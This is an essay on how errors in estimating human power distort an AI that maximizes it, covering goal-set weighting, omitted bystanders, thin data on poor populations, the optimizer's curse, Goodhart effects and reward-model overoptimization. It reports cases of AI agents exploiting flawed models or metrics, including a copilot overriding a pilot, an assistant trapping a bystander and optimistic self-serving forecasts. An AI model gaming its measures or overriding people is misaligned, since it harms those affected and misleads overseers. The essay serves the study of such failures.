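The set of possible goals can also distort the estimate. Suppose a language model lists ten goals concerning a person's health, work and family, and 1,000 goals of painting a wall a particular shade. Being able to attain the first ten goals is worth 3.3 bits, and being able to paint the wall any of the 1,000 shades is worth 10 bits. Once the person has the paint, being able to attain the other ten goals adds only 0.014 bits, so an AI using this list would prioritize the paint.

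Heitzig and Potham also warn that some goals are much broader than others and that someone could manipulate the list of goals. Counting every state of the world model as a goal would remove the need for a list, but the result would then depend on how finely the model divides the world. If the model distinguishes the positions of seven irrelevant switches, a person who can set them all gains 7 bits. Their 2025 paper had rejected single states as goals, partly because the measure would not behave well when someone refined the world model.

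Some conclusions hold even when the list of goals is badly weighted. In one of the 2025 examples, the AI divides money between two people. The world has several yes-or-no features, and someone decides each by a coin toss unless paid one unit to choose a particular result. An even split is best when all goals count equally. Heitzig and Potham show that it remains best when goals that involve more features count less, and also when the weight doubles with each additional feature. Both people have the same possible goals, so a wrong weight changes their power in the same way and favors neither. If the list described one person's goals in finer detail than the other's, the error would affect their power differently.

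A bad list is a flaw in the metric, so a better world model would not correct it.

### People the model leaves out

A person missing from the AI's model adds nothing to the total shortfall. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, adding a person with unlimited power also leaves the total unchanged. Leaving someone out therefore affects the AI's decisions in the same way as assuming that this person can do anything.

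For example, suppose two people each have 3 bits of power, with ξ = 1. An action gives one of them a fourth bit and takes all three from the other. If the model includes only the person who gains, the estimated power effect is +1 bit. If it includes both, the present aggregate falls from 2 bits to about −0.1, so the true effect is about −2.1 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect disagreements over who counts as human when the method is used on a large scale, but a model can also omit someone because its designers had a single user in mind.

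In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues at the University of Washington tested what happens then. A simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant share a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal cell and get a new goal when they reach it. The assistant can move boxes, and it learns to maximize the user's empowerment, measured as the information that the user's actions carry about the state three steps later. For comparison, the researchers also trained an assistant that infers the user's goal and helps with it. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

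| What the assistant can do | Share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal cell and then stood on that cell for the rest of the run. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it in place, since the user never had a goal there.

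These losses occur because the assistant's objective left out the bystander, not because of random error in the estimates. Even a perfect estimate of the user's empowerment would have left the bystander unprotected. Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough to outweigh any benefits the bystander gets from the assistant's other actions.

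The results are less one-sided than the highest figure, 96%, suggests. That figure is for the assistant that infers goals. With the assistant that maximizes empowerment, the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in 44% to 73% of layouts. Giving the assistant more abilities also did not always make things worse. The researchers think an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They attribute the low figure for the assistant that could freeze the bystander to its false assumption that the bystander moved at random, which meant that its estimate of the user's empowerment already allowed for interference. This error happened to protect the bystander, but a designer could hardly rely on that.

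Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. This method requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

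### Learned stand-ins for power

Outside small simulated worlds, an AI can't add up a person's chances of reaching every goal, so researchers substitute quantities that are easier to compute, and these add their own errors.

As Heitzig and Potham describe it, Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely the final states vary when a person acts at random. Such a measure can fail to distinguish control from chance. Two outcomes each occur half the time whether a person picks between them at random or a coin toss decides. But with ζ = 2 and no other goals, the person has 1 bit of power when they can choose the outcome and −1 bit when the coin decides it.

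Du and colleagues also tested an AI copilot in a game in which a human pilot lands a spacecraft on the moon. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, since landing would have reduced the number of states it could still reach. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant took this as proof that empowerment is not safe to maximize. The post's author attributed the hovering to the short time horizon, and argued that if fuel were limited and a crash meant death, an AI that looked far enough ahead would land. That reply works for the spacecraft, but it makes the result depend on the choice of horizon. The same participant argued that an AI with a very long horizon might never let people spend their money.

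In 2024, Myers, Ellis and colleagues replaced the variation of final states with a learned measure. They trained a neural network to represent states so that it could approximate the information a person's actions carry about the future. This let them work with larger environments, but the measure still doesn't account for which differences between states matter to anyone.

Recent work has extended such methods much further, though often to measure the power of AI agents themselves. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to seek situations in which it could do many different things. The agent first learns a repertoire of skills. A classifier then predicts which skill the agent used from where it started and where it ended up. If the predictions are accurate, the skills lead to recognizably different results, so the agent has a lot of control in that starting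 situation. A second policy learns to seek out situations that score highly on this measure. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way gathered resources, made tools and built shelters at night when enemies appeared.

In theory, the method's average score is a lower bound on the agent's true empowerment. If the bound holds, an AI that selects by these scores will not overestimate empowerment, but it could still choose badly. The score may be close to the truth where the agent has practiced its skills and far too low elsewhere, which would make familiar situations look better than unfamiliar ones.

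In practice the protection is weaker, because the bound holds for the average over new cases, and a classifier that has memorized its training data can score too high on that data. Ji and colleagues report that one version of their classifier strongly overfitted to the starting situation, and they used a different version for the continuous environments. They also warn that an agent can get a high score by controlling variables that don't matter. In Crafter they therefore counted only the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because control over health would include the skill of damaging it. They still had to decide which variables were worth controlling, much as anyone using Heitzig and Potham's measure has to choose the goal set.

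Applying this to human power would also be difficult because a person can't try out skills thousands of times to see where they lead, as an agent in a game can, especially when the skills are dangerous or irreversible. The AI would have to run the trials on a simulated person, so its score would be a lower bound on what the simulated person can do. That score can still be too high for the real person if the simulation makes better choices.

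## How combining many people's power changes the effect of errors

An AI that serves many people rates its actions by the aggregate P, in which a person with I bits of power contributes a shortfall of 2^(−ξ·I). Errors in estimating a person's power therefore affect the AI's choices strongly when that person is among the least powerful, and hardly at all when that person is very powerful.

### Errors about the weakest person

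Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit and 5 bits of power. Their shortfalls are 1/2 and 1/32, which gives P ≈ 0.91. The next table shows how an error in either person's estimated power changes P and a simple sum of the two people's power.

| The AI's error | Change in P | Change in the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the weaker person by 1 bit | +0.92 | +1 |
| Overestimates the stronger person by 1 bit | +0.04 | +1 |
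| Overestimates the weaker person by 20 bits | +4.09 | +20 |
| Overestimates the stronger person by 20 bits | +0.09 | +20 |
| Underestimates the stronger person by 5 bits | −1.50 | −5 |

A small error of e bits in the estimate of person h's power changes P by about ξ · w_h · e, where w_h is that person's share of the total shortfall. Here the weaker person's share is 94% and the stronger person's is 6%.

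The fourth row shows the main advantage of P. A shortfall can't drop below zero, so a wrongly predicted gain for the stronger person, however large, lowers the total by at most 1/32 and barely improves the action's score. The limit is much looser for the weaker person, and someone alone in the model has no limit. P also doesn't limit the effect of wrongly predicted losses, so the AI may reject a good action because it mistakenly expects the action to ruin someone powerful.

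When the AI picks the action with the highest estimated P, it tends to pick one whose benefit to the weaker person is overestimated. Suppose it considers 100 actions aimed at the weaker person and 100 aimed at the stronger one. None of them changes anyone's power, but the AI's estimates of their effects have errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit. In each group, the best-looking action seems to add about 2.5 bits to the person's power. This raises the estimate of P by about 2.2 bits for the weaker person but only about 0.07 bits for the stronger one, so the AI almost always picks a useless action that seems to help the weaker person. Giving more weight to the weaker person's gains also has its intended effect, which is to make the AI look first for real ways to help that person.

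### Whether data are thinnest on people with little power

This would be a smaller problem if the AI knew most about the people with the least power. Nobody has measured power in Heitzig and Potham's sense across whole populations, but there is evidence on poverty, which limits what people can attain.

Models learn about people partly from digital records, but the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people are offline. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a Xinhua news agency article on the same estimates, reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Conversations with AI systems are even more unevenly distributed. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *Data for Development*, report 50 times as much ChatGPT use per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. A model of human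 behavior trained on such conversations would mostly describe people in rich countries.

Surveys can reach people who are offline, but many are old or have stopped. In nearly 60% of low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old. In early 2025 the US government stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which halted more than two dozen of them. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that these are the only nationally representative population surveys in some countries. The program has since received a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation, and other donors are paying to complete selected surveys. Hunger monitoring has also weakened. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories in the main annual report on food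 crises had no usable data on acute food insecurity.

The pattern has exceptions. Prinsloo and Stacy name Burkina Faso and Senegal among the countries whose statistics are as good as those of much richer ones. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) predicted wealth from satellite images in ten countries. Urban areas were richer on average in all ten, but in seven the predictions distinguished richer from poorer places better within rural areas than within urban ones.

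Thin data can bias estimates as well as make them noisier. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) uses African survey data to show that models trained on satellite images tend to overestimate the wealth of poor places and underestimate that of rich ones. This happens because, when the images give little information about wealth, a model minimizes its average error by predicting something close to the average. Aiken and colleagues found the same bias between rural and urban areas. In their simulations of aid programs, rural areas received too little aid because they were ranked as wealthier than they were.

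If estimates of power had this bias, the AI would underestimate how much help the weakest people need. Suppose the estimates lie 30% closer to the average than the true values. The two people with 1 and 5 bits then appear to have 1.6 and 4.4 bits, and the weaker person's share of the total shortfall falls from 94% to 87%. The bias also makes the benefits of actions look smaller, which partly offsets the optimizer's curse. An action that gives the weaker person one more bit appears to give only 0.7 bits, and the estimated rise in P is 0.59 instead of 0.92.

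Outdated data can make a country look richer or poorer than it is. A projection from Nigeria's 2018 survey put poverty in 2022 at 34.8%, but a new survey found 41.8%. Ghana's reported GDP, by contrast, had been too low, and it rose by more than 60% in 2010 when the country updated its data and methods. So the evidence supports the claim that estimates are often noisier for poor people, but not that they always make poor people look better off.

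### People in the wrong place on the map

Researchers disagree about whether maps also leave poor people out. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, compared population maps with the numbers of people resettled for dams and concluded that even the most accurate map misses half of the rural population. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, reply that the maps mostly misplace these people, typically into the nearest larger settlement. They add that some people had moved away long before the dams were finished, and that one German site had only about 13 residents, so a small miscount there produces a large percentage error. WorldPop, which makes some of the maps, says in *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* that the differences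 between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison includes the five kilometers around each reservoir.

The critics have the better case on the total number of rural people. But mapping people in the wrong place can still mislead an AI that has to choose which of several valleys to flood for a dam. If the map puts a village's inhabitants five kilometers from where they live, they still count toward the total, but the AI expects the flood to leave their power unchanged. The valley with the fewest people on the map looks best, so the AI tends to choose a valley where the map shows too few.

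### Independent and shared errors

With many people, some errors cancel. If n people are equally powerful and ξ = 1, each contributes 1/n of the total shortfall, and small errors change P by about their average. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For 100 people and σ = 1 bit, the standard deviation of the error in P is about 0.1 bits. An AI choosing among 100 equally good actions would then overestimate P for its chosen action by about 0.3 bits because of selection, compared with 2.5 bits if it served one person.

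Independent errors also make the AI underestimate P, because underestimating someone by 1 bit adds more to the total shortfall than overestimating someone by 1 bit removes. With normal errors and many people, the underestimate is about 0.35 · σ² bits, or 1.4 bits at σ = 2 bits. In the example with 100 people, the underestimate is slightly larger than the 0.3 bits that selection adds, so on average the AI would slightly underestimate P for the action it picks. It would also rate an action lower if its effects on individuals were harder to predict.

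Errors the AI makes about everyone don't cancel. If the AI overestimates everyone by 1 bit, P is 1 bit too high whether there are two people or a billion. In the earlier example of the 147-item menu, the AI overestimated one person's power by 4.1 bits. If it makes the same mistake about 100 people and offers each this menu, P is also 4.1 bits too high.

Even weakly related errors remove most of the benefit of large numbers. If the errors about any two people have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

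σ² · [r + (1 − r)/n]

If the error in each person's estimate has a standard deviation of σ = 1 bit and the errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.1, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.33 bits for 100 people and 0.32 bits for a million. An AI that uses one model of human behavior for everyone should expect some correlation between its errors for different people.

How much the optimizer's curse matters also depends on whether an action's true effects vary from person to person. The next table shows what share of the chosen action's estimated advantage over the average action is real, for 100 equally powerful people. Effects and errors are small, normally distributed and equally large for each person.

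| | Errors independent across people | Errors the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| True effects the same for everyone | 99% | 50% |
| True effects independent across people | 50% | 1% |

In the top left cell, the action helps everyone, as clean water does, and the AI makes a separate error about each person. In the bottom right cell, almost none of the predicted gain is real. Each action there helps some people and harms others, so its true effects nearly cancel, while the AI makes the same error about everyone.

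These figures also assume that people are equally powerful. In a very unequal population, P depends on so few people that errors hardly cancel. Suppose one person has 0 bits and 99 others have 10 bits each. That person makes up 91% of the total shortfall, and if all errors are small, independent and equal in size, the error in P is 91% as large as the error in the estimate of a single person's power.

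### The last binary choice

Heitzig and Potham want to protect people from losing their last bit of power, which is the ability to choose between two goals. Corollary 4.1 of their 2026 paper states that if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. Before the loss, the k + 1 people have a combined shortfall of (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 under this condition. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits has a shortfall of 1 and the others' shortfalls are still above 0, so the total rises and P falls.

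At ξ = 1, the value recommended in the 2025 paper, k can only be 1. Gains to two other people justify the loss if each goes from 1 bit to slightly more than 2. Preventing gains to a million others with 1 bit each from outweighing one person's loss would take a ξ of about 20. The protection is stronger when the others already have more power, since they have less shortfall to remove. If the others have 5 bits each, gains can make up for the loss at ξ = 1 only if they go to at least 17 people.

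The protection also applies only to estimated power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and an action gives one of them a second bit but takes the other's only bit. If the AI wrongly believes that the other person keeps that bit, it expects P to rise by 0.42, but P actually falls by 0.32. By the corollary, no gain to one person could justify the other's loss, but the AI doesn't know about the loss.

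The AI can also detect a loss but underestimate how serious it is. Suppose someone has 1 bit of power, the AI estimates that they have 5, and an action takes 1 bit from them. The AI calculates that the drop from 5 bits to 4 adds 1/32 to the total shortfall, but the actual drop from 1 bit to 0 adds 1/2. The AI would accept this loss if another person with 1 bit gained 0.1 bits.

Imagined gains can also break the protection. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and the AI considers taking one person's bit to offer the other two longer menus. It overestimates how well people choose, so it expects the menus to raise each of the two to 2.2 bits, but they would actually stay at 1. The AI expects P to rise by 0.06 and acts, but P falls by 0.42. An imagined gain for only one person would not have been enough to make the AI act, so an error that affects its estimates for several people at once is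 especially dangerous here.

Smaller losses have much less protection. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that, if k is large, taking one of k options from a person can be offset by giving five more to someone who has 2k. With k = 100, the stronger person would go from 200 options to 205, a gain of less than 0.04 bits. Even a tiny overestimate of the stronger person's power could therefore lead the AI to take an option from the weaker person.

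### Compared with a plain sum

A plain sum of individual power leads to different mistakes. Suppose 20 people have 1 bit each, and an action would take all power from 19 of them. The AI wrongly believes that the action would also give the remaining person 20 more bits. The estimated sum rises by 1 bit, so an AI that maximizes the sum would act, and 19 people would lose all their power for a gain that doesn't exist. Under P with ξ = 1, the same action appears to lower the aggregate by 0.93 bits, so the AI rejects it. Heitzig and Potham's axioms also rule out a plain sum, because they require P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one.

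The sum is less sensitive than P to errors about how much power people already have. If the AI overestimates someone's power by 4 bits under every action, including doing nothing, the error adds 4 to every total and changes no decision. Under P, the same error divides the person's shortfall by 16, so the AI gives too little weight to everything that happens to them. A satellite map that makes poor places look richer would cause the AI to underweight the people there under P, even if the AI predicted the effects of its actions perfectly.

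Which objective is better also depends on whose power the AI estimates poorly. Suppose the true effects of actions on the two people with 1 and 5 bits are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits each. The errors are also independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits for one person and 0.05 bits for the other. Under the sum, 32% of the chosen action's estimated advantage is real, whichever person the AI knows less about. Under P, the share is 79% if the AI knows less about the stronger person and 20% if it knows less about the weaker one.

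As the parameter ξ approaches zero, P ranks actions like the plain sum, and as ξ grows, its ranking depends more and more on the estimated power of the weakest person alone. At ξ = 0.5, the person with 1 bit makes up 80% of the total shortfall, compared with 94% at ξ = 1. A lower ξ reduces the influence of errors about this person, but it also protects their last bit less. At ξ = 0.5, a large enough gain to just one other person with 1 bit can justify taking that last bit.

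## How stronger search finds the model's errors

When errors are normally distributed with equal variance, comparing more actions slowly widens the gap between the human power the AI estimates for its chosen action and the power that results, but its choices keep improving. If the errors are instead rare and large, a model can be nearly perfect on average and still lead an AI to do serious harm, because a long search reaches the few actions about which the model is badly wrong.

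### A trap in one action out of 10,000

Suppose one action in 10,000 is a trap. The AI estimates that it increases people's power by 10 bits, but it actually reduces their power by 5 bits. The AI correctly rates all other actions at 0. A trap therefore seems to multiply the number of goals people can attain by about 1,000, when it actually divides that number by 32.

This model is very accurate by ordinary standards, with an average error of 0.0015 bits and a root-mean-square error of 0.15 bits. If an AI acted at random, people would lose only 0.0005 bits per action on average. But an AI that samples n actions and takes the one with the highest estimate will take a trap whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

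| Actions sampled (n) | Chance of taking a trap | Average estimate of the chosen action | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 bits | −0.05 bits |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 bits | −0.5 bits |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.3 bits | −3.2 bits |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 bits | −5.0 bits |

If the errors were normally distributed with the same root mean square, an AI choosing among 100,000 equally good actions would overestimate human power under its chosen action by about 0.7 bits, but people would lose nothing.

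Developers of language models use the same procedure, which they call best-of-n. The model writes n answers, and a reward model (a learned scorer) picks one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n can only return answers the model might have given anyway, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on n and on how likely the model is to produce that exploit.

A commenter on the forum post *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* thinks that fairly weak assumptions about the errors are enough to ensure that optimizing leaves people no worse off than not optimizing. The trap violates those assumptions because the model makes large errors about its harmful actions and no others.

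Real searches also find good actions. If we change the example so that one action in 1,000 is truly worth 3 bits and the AI rates it correctly, searching helps at first. The average true effect rises to about 1.3 bits at 1,400 sampled actions, then declines. Beyond about 4,700 sampled actions, people would be better off if the AI did nothing.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate such a turning point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. In the example, the turning point depends on how common traps are. A tester would have to check about 30,000 random actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one trap, and checking an action may mean taking it. Maier and colleagues also think strong optimization plausibly leads to serious harm by default. That claim is harder to defend in general because it depends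 on how the errors are distributed.

### Why a very high estimate can be mostly error

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 0 bits or 1 bit, and the AI's estimate of it is V. A good action needs an error of V − 1 to get this estimate, and a useless one needs an error of V. If f is the probability density of the errors, the odds that the action is good are

f(V − 1) / f(V)

The next table gives the action's expected true effect for three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has heavy tails, which shrink only as a power of the error.

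| Estimate V | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (t, 3 degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.82 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 5 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 10 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 100 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.51 bits |

With normal errors, an error of 10 bits is so much rarer than one of 9 that an action estimated at 10 bits is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, each additional bit makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher estimate gives no further information about the action. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 bits is nearly as likely as one of 99, so an estimate of 100 bits gives almost no information, and the action can be expected to be about as good as one picked at random.

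Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimizing is harmful. The last column of the table shows the weak form, because the expected effect falls back to the average of 0.5 bits but not below it.

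Harm requires something more, such as errors that tend to be larger for worse actions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and constructs a case in which the gap between the measure and the goal tends to be larger where the goal is less well achieved. In that case, maximizing the measure pushes the goal to its minimum. Drastic, unfamiliar actions could fit this pattern for an AI that aims to increase human power, because a model trained on ordinary life predicts them badly and many of them do damage.

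#### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model while penalizing it for departing from its original behavior. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model has heavy-tailed errors. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful.

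The penalty fails when the probability of an error falls too slowly as the error's size increases. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². Errors above 100 million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 10,000 increases the average reward by at least 10,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The policy is hardly more useful, because it behaves as before in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x) instead, the same increase in reward would require a divergence of about 10,000 nats, and the penalty would prevent it.

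Best-of-n is less exposed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tails of the reward shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the reward that best-of-n can reach grows at most as fast as (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = ½, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples makes this limit four times as high. The result does not cover tails that shrink as a power of the error, like those in the table's last column. It also limits only the estimated power of the chosen answer, so people can still lose power, as in the trap example, where they lose 5 bits even though no estimate exceeds 10.

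#### Harm without heavy tails

Normal errors can do damage too if they are larger for some actions than for others. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and later gets worse. The turnover comes at roughly

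n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose familiar actions are truly worth 1 bit of human power and the AI estimates them with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Also suppose that unfamiliar actions are worth nothing and the AI estimates them with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The formula gives n* ≈ 7, but this is only a rough guide. On average, the best-looking unfamiliar action overtakes the best-looking familiar one at about 27 actions of each kind. With 1,000 of each, the highest estimate averages 3.2 bits for unfamiliar actions and 2.6 bits for familiar ones, so the AI usually picks a useless action.

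A flawed metric can make search harmful even if the model has no errors. Suppose a person has x options at work and y in private life, with x + y = 10. If they can combine these options freely, they have log₂(xy) bits of power. A metric that counts only x keeps rising as the AI shifts options toward work. True power rises from 4 bits at x = 2 to 4.6 bits at x = 5, then falls to 3.2 bits at x = 9. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020) proves that if an AI optimizes an incomplete metric until it settles on a final state, it drives everything the metric omits to its lowest possible level. Under conditions such as diminishing returns, the true value can fall as far as those lowest levels allow.

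### Overestimates inside a plan

An AI that plans ahead also compares the actions it could take at every later step. In Q-learning, a standard method, it estimates an action's value as the immediate score plus the discounted value of the next state. It sets that state's value to the highest estimate among the actions available there. As in Gelman's decision tree, this maximum is too high on average, and the method passes the excess back to the previous step, where the AI again takes a maximum.

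Suppose every state offers 10 equally good actions, and the estimates of their values have fresh, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate in each state is then about 0.15 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total overestimate at the start of a plan approaches 0.15/(1 − 0.99), or about 15, as the plan gets longer. This is a hundred times the overestimate from a single step.

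The excess affects decisions only because it varies between states. It is larger where the AI has more options or understands them less. With the same errors, the excess is 0.06 per step in a state with 2 actions and 0.32 in one with 1,000. The planner therefore overvalues situations that give it many options, which is a problem because it is supposed to create options for people.

The main equations in both papers by Heitzig and Potham calculate a state's value by averaging over the actions the AI might take there, weighted by the probabilities of its own soft policy, instead of taking the maximum. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the AI is still more likely to choose actions it overestimates. The neural-network version in the supplement to the 2025 paper trains the network on the highest estimate in the next state, which restores the full bias. The resulting values are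 also for a future in which the AI always takes the action that looks best, although it will actually choose at random among several. Elsewhere in the supplement, Heitzig and Potham suggest nearly the opposite, that the AI could calculate values as if it will later act more randomly than it really will, which would make it more careful about its own future mistakes.

Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) describes a well-known fix. The AI learns two sets of estimates, A and B, from separate experience. It uses A to pick the action that looks best in the next state and B to value that action, and it swaps their roles on other updates. This applies the earlier safeguard, choosing with one model and evaluating with another, to every step of a plan. In the example with 10 equally good actions, the average excess drops from 0.15 to zero. If the actions differ in value, the method tends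 to underestimate the state's value instead, because A sometimes picks an action that isn't the best.

The 2025 neural-network version keeps a second copy of its network to stabilize training, but the same copy both picks the action and estimates its value. Even real double Q-learning would fail if its two sets of estimates shared an error. If both sets come from simulations in one model that rates a trap at +10 bits, the action chosen using one set will be the trap, and the other set will overvalue it too.

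### Experiments with learned models

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gives an early example of an agent exploiting a learned model. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a video game, and its score was the number of time steps it survived. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game and trained the agent entirely inside the imitation. In some versions, the agent found a way of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from ever firing, but this movement did not work in the real game. The researchers could make the imitation's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature.

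| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored about 210 in the real game, so training at the lowest temperature had improved the agent's score only in the model. Adding randomness to the model helped because the agent could no longer rely on one exact flaw. Too much randomness made the model harder than the real game and made the agent worse.

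Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

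d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original behavior, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Because the true standard was itself a model, its score could be measured exactly, but the experiment left out anything people care about that the gold model misses.

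More recent tests show how much the shape of the errors matters. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n with up to 512 candidates whose true values lay in a limited range, and varied the kind of error and the correlation. Across the 54 main combinations, the choices eventually got worse in 24, kept improving in 20, and leveled off or peaked at the edge of the tested range in 10. Normal errors never led to a downturn, and Laplace errors led to a plateau. Errors from t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom led to a downturn at every correlation. With 10 degrees of freedom the result was borderline, and with 30 the choices kept improving, as with normal errors.

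These results match the table of expected effects above because both rest on the assumption that errors add to the true value. But in a further test, where the size of the errors varied, the largest drop made best-of-n worse than picking a candidate at random. In one of the failing cases the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so a developer who checked only how well it ranks typical candidates could miss the problem.

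Whether real systems have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. This is somewhat reassuring about language models, but less so about world models, which have to predict the effects of actions nobody has taken. A test can also miss the tail. Testing 10,000 random actions would miss the trap entirely 37% of the time, and every measured error would then be exactly zero.

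### Wishful thinking

In all these cases the AI searches over actions while the model stays fixed. The problem gets worse if something also selects the model for giving high estimates. "Wishful thinking", which Heitzig and Potham warn about, could arise this way without any intention to deceive. Suppose one training process adjusts both the AI's actions and its model of people, and rewards high estimated power. In the earlier menu example, it could lift the highest estimate from 2.4 to 5.2 bits by raising β_h from 3 to 5, which is much easier than helping anyone. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham add that the model's level of detail and the set of possible goals could drift toward convenient values in the same way.

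Training the world model only for accuracy removes this incentive, but developers can bring it back by accident. If they train 10 equally accurate models whose overall estimates of human power have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and keep the model with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5 bits on average.

A prediction can also change what it predicts, which researchers call performativity. People told they will probably succeed may try harder, and investors may fund them. Human power is especially sensitive to this effect because it depends on what people would do, which depends on what they expect. An AI that maximizes its estimate of human power could then choose its forecasts for the behavior they produce. Some of those forecasts would come true and give people more power, but people could no longer take them as the AI's honest opinion.

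### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

One proposed answer is to separate predicting from choosing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only estimates how probable statements are. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims, so "someone wrote that X" is not taken to mean that X is true. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions by their accuracy after release, because a predictor could improve that accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

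The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats an answer as an input set from outside and predicts what would happen if the system published it. Separate, auditable code controls publication and withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

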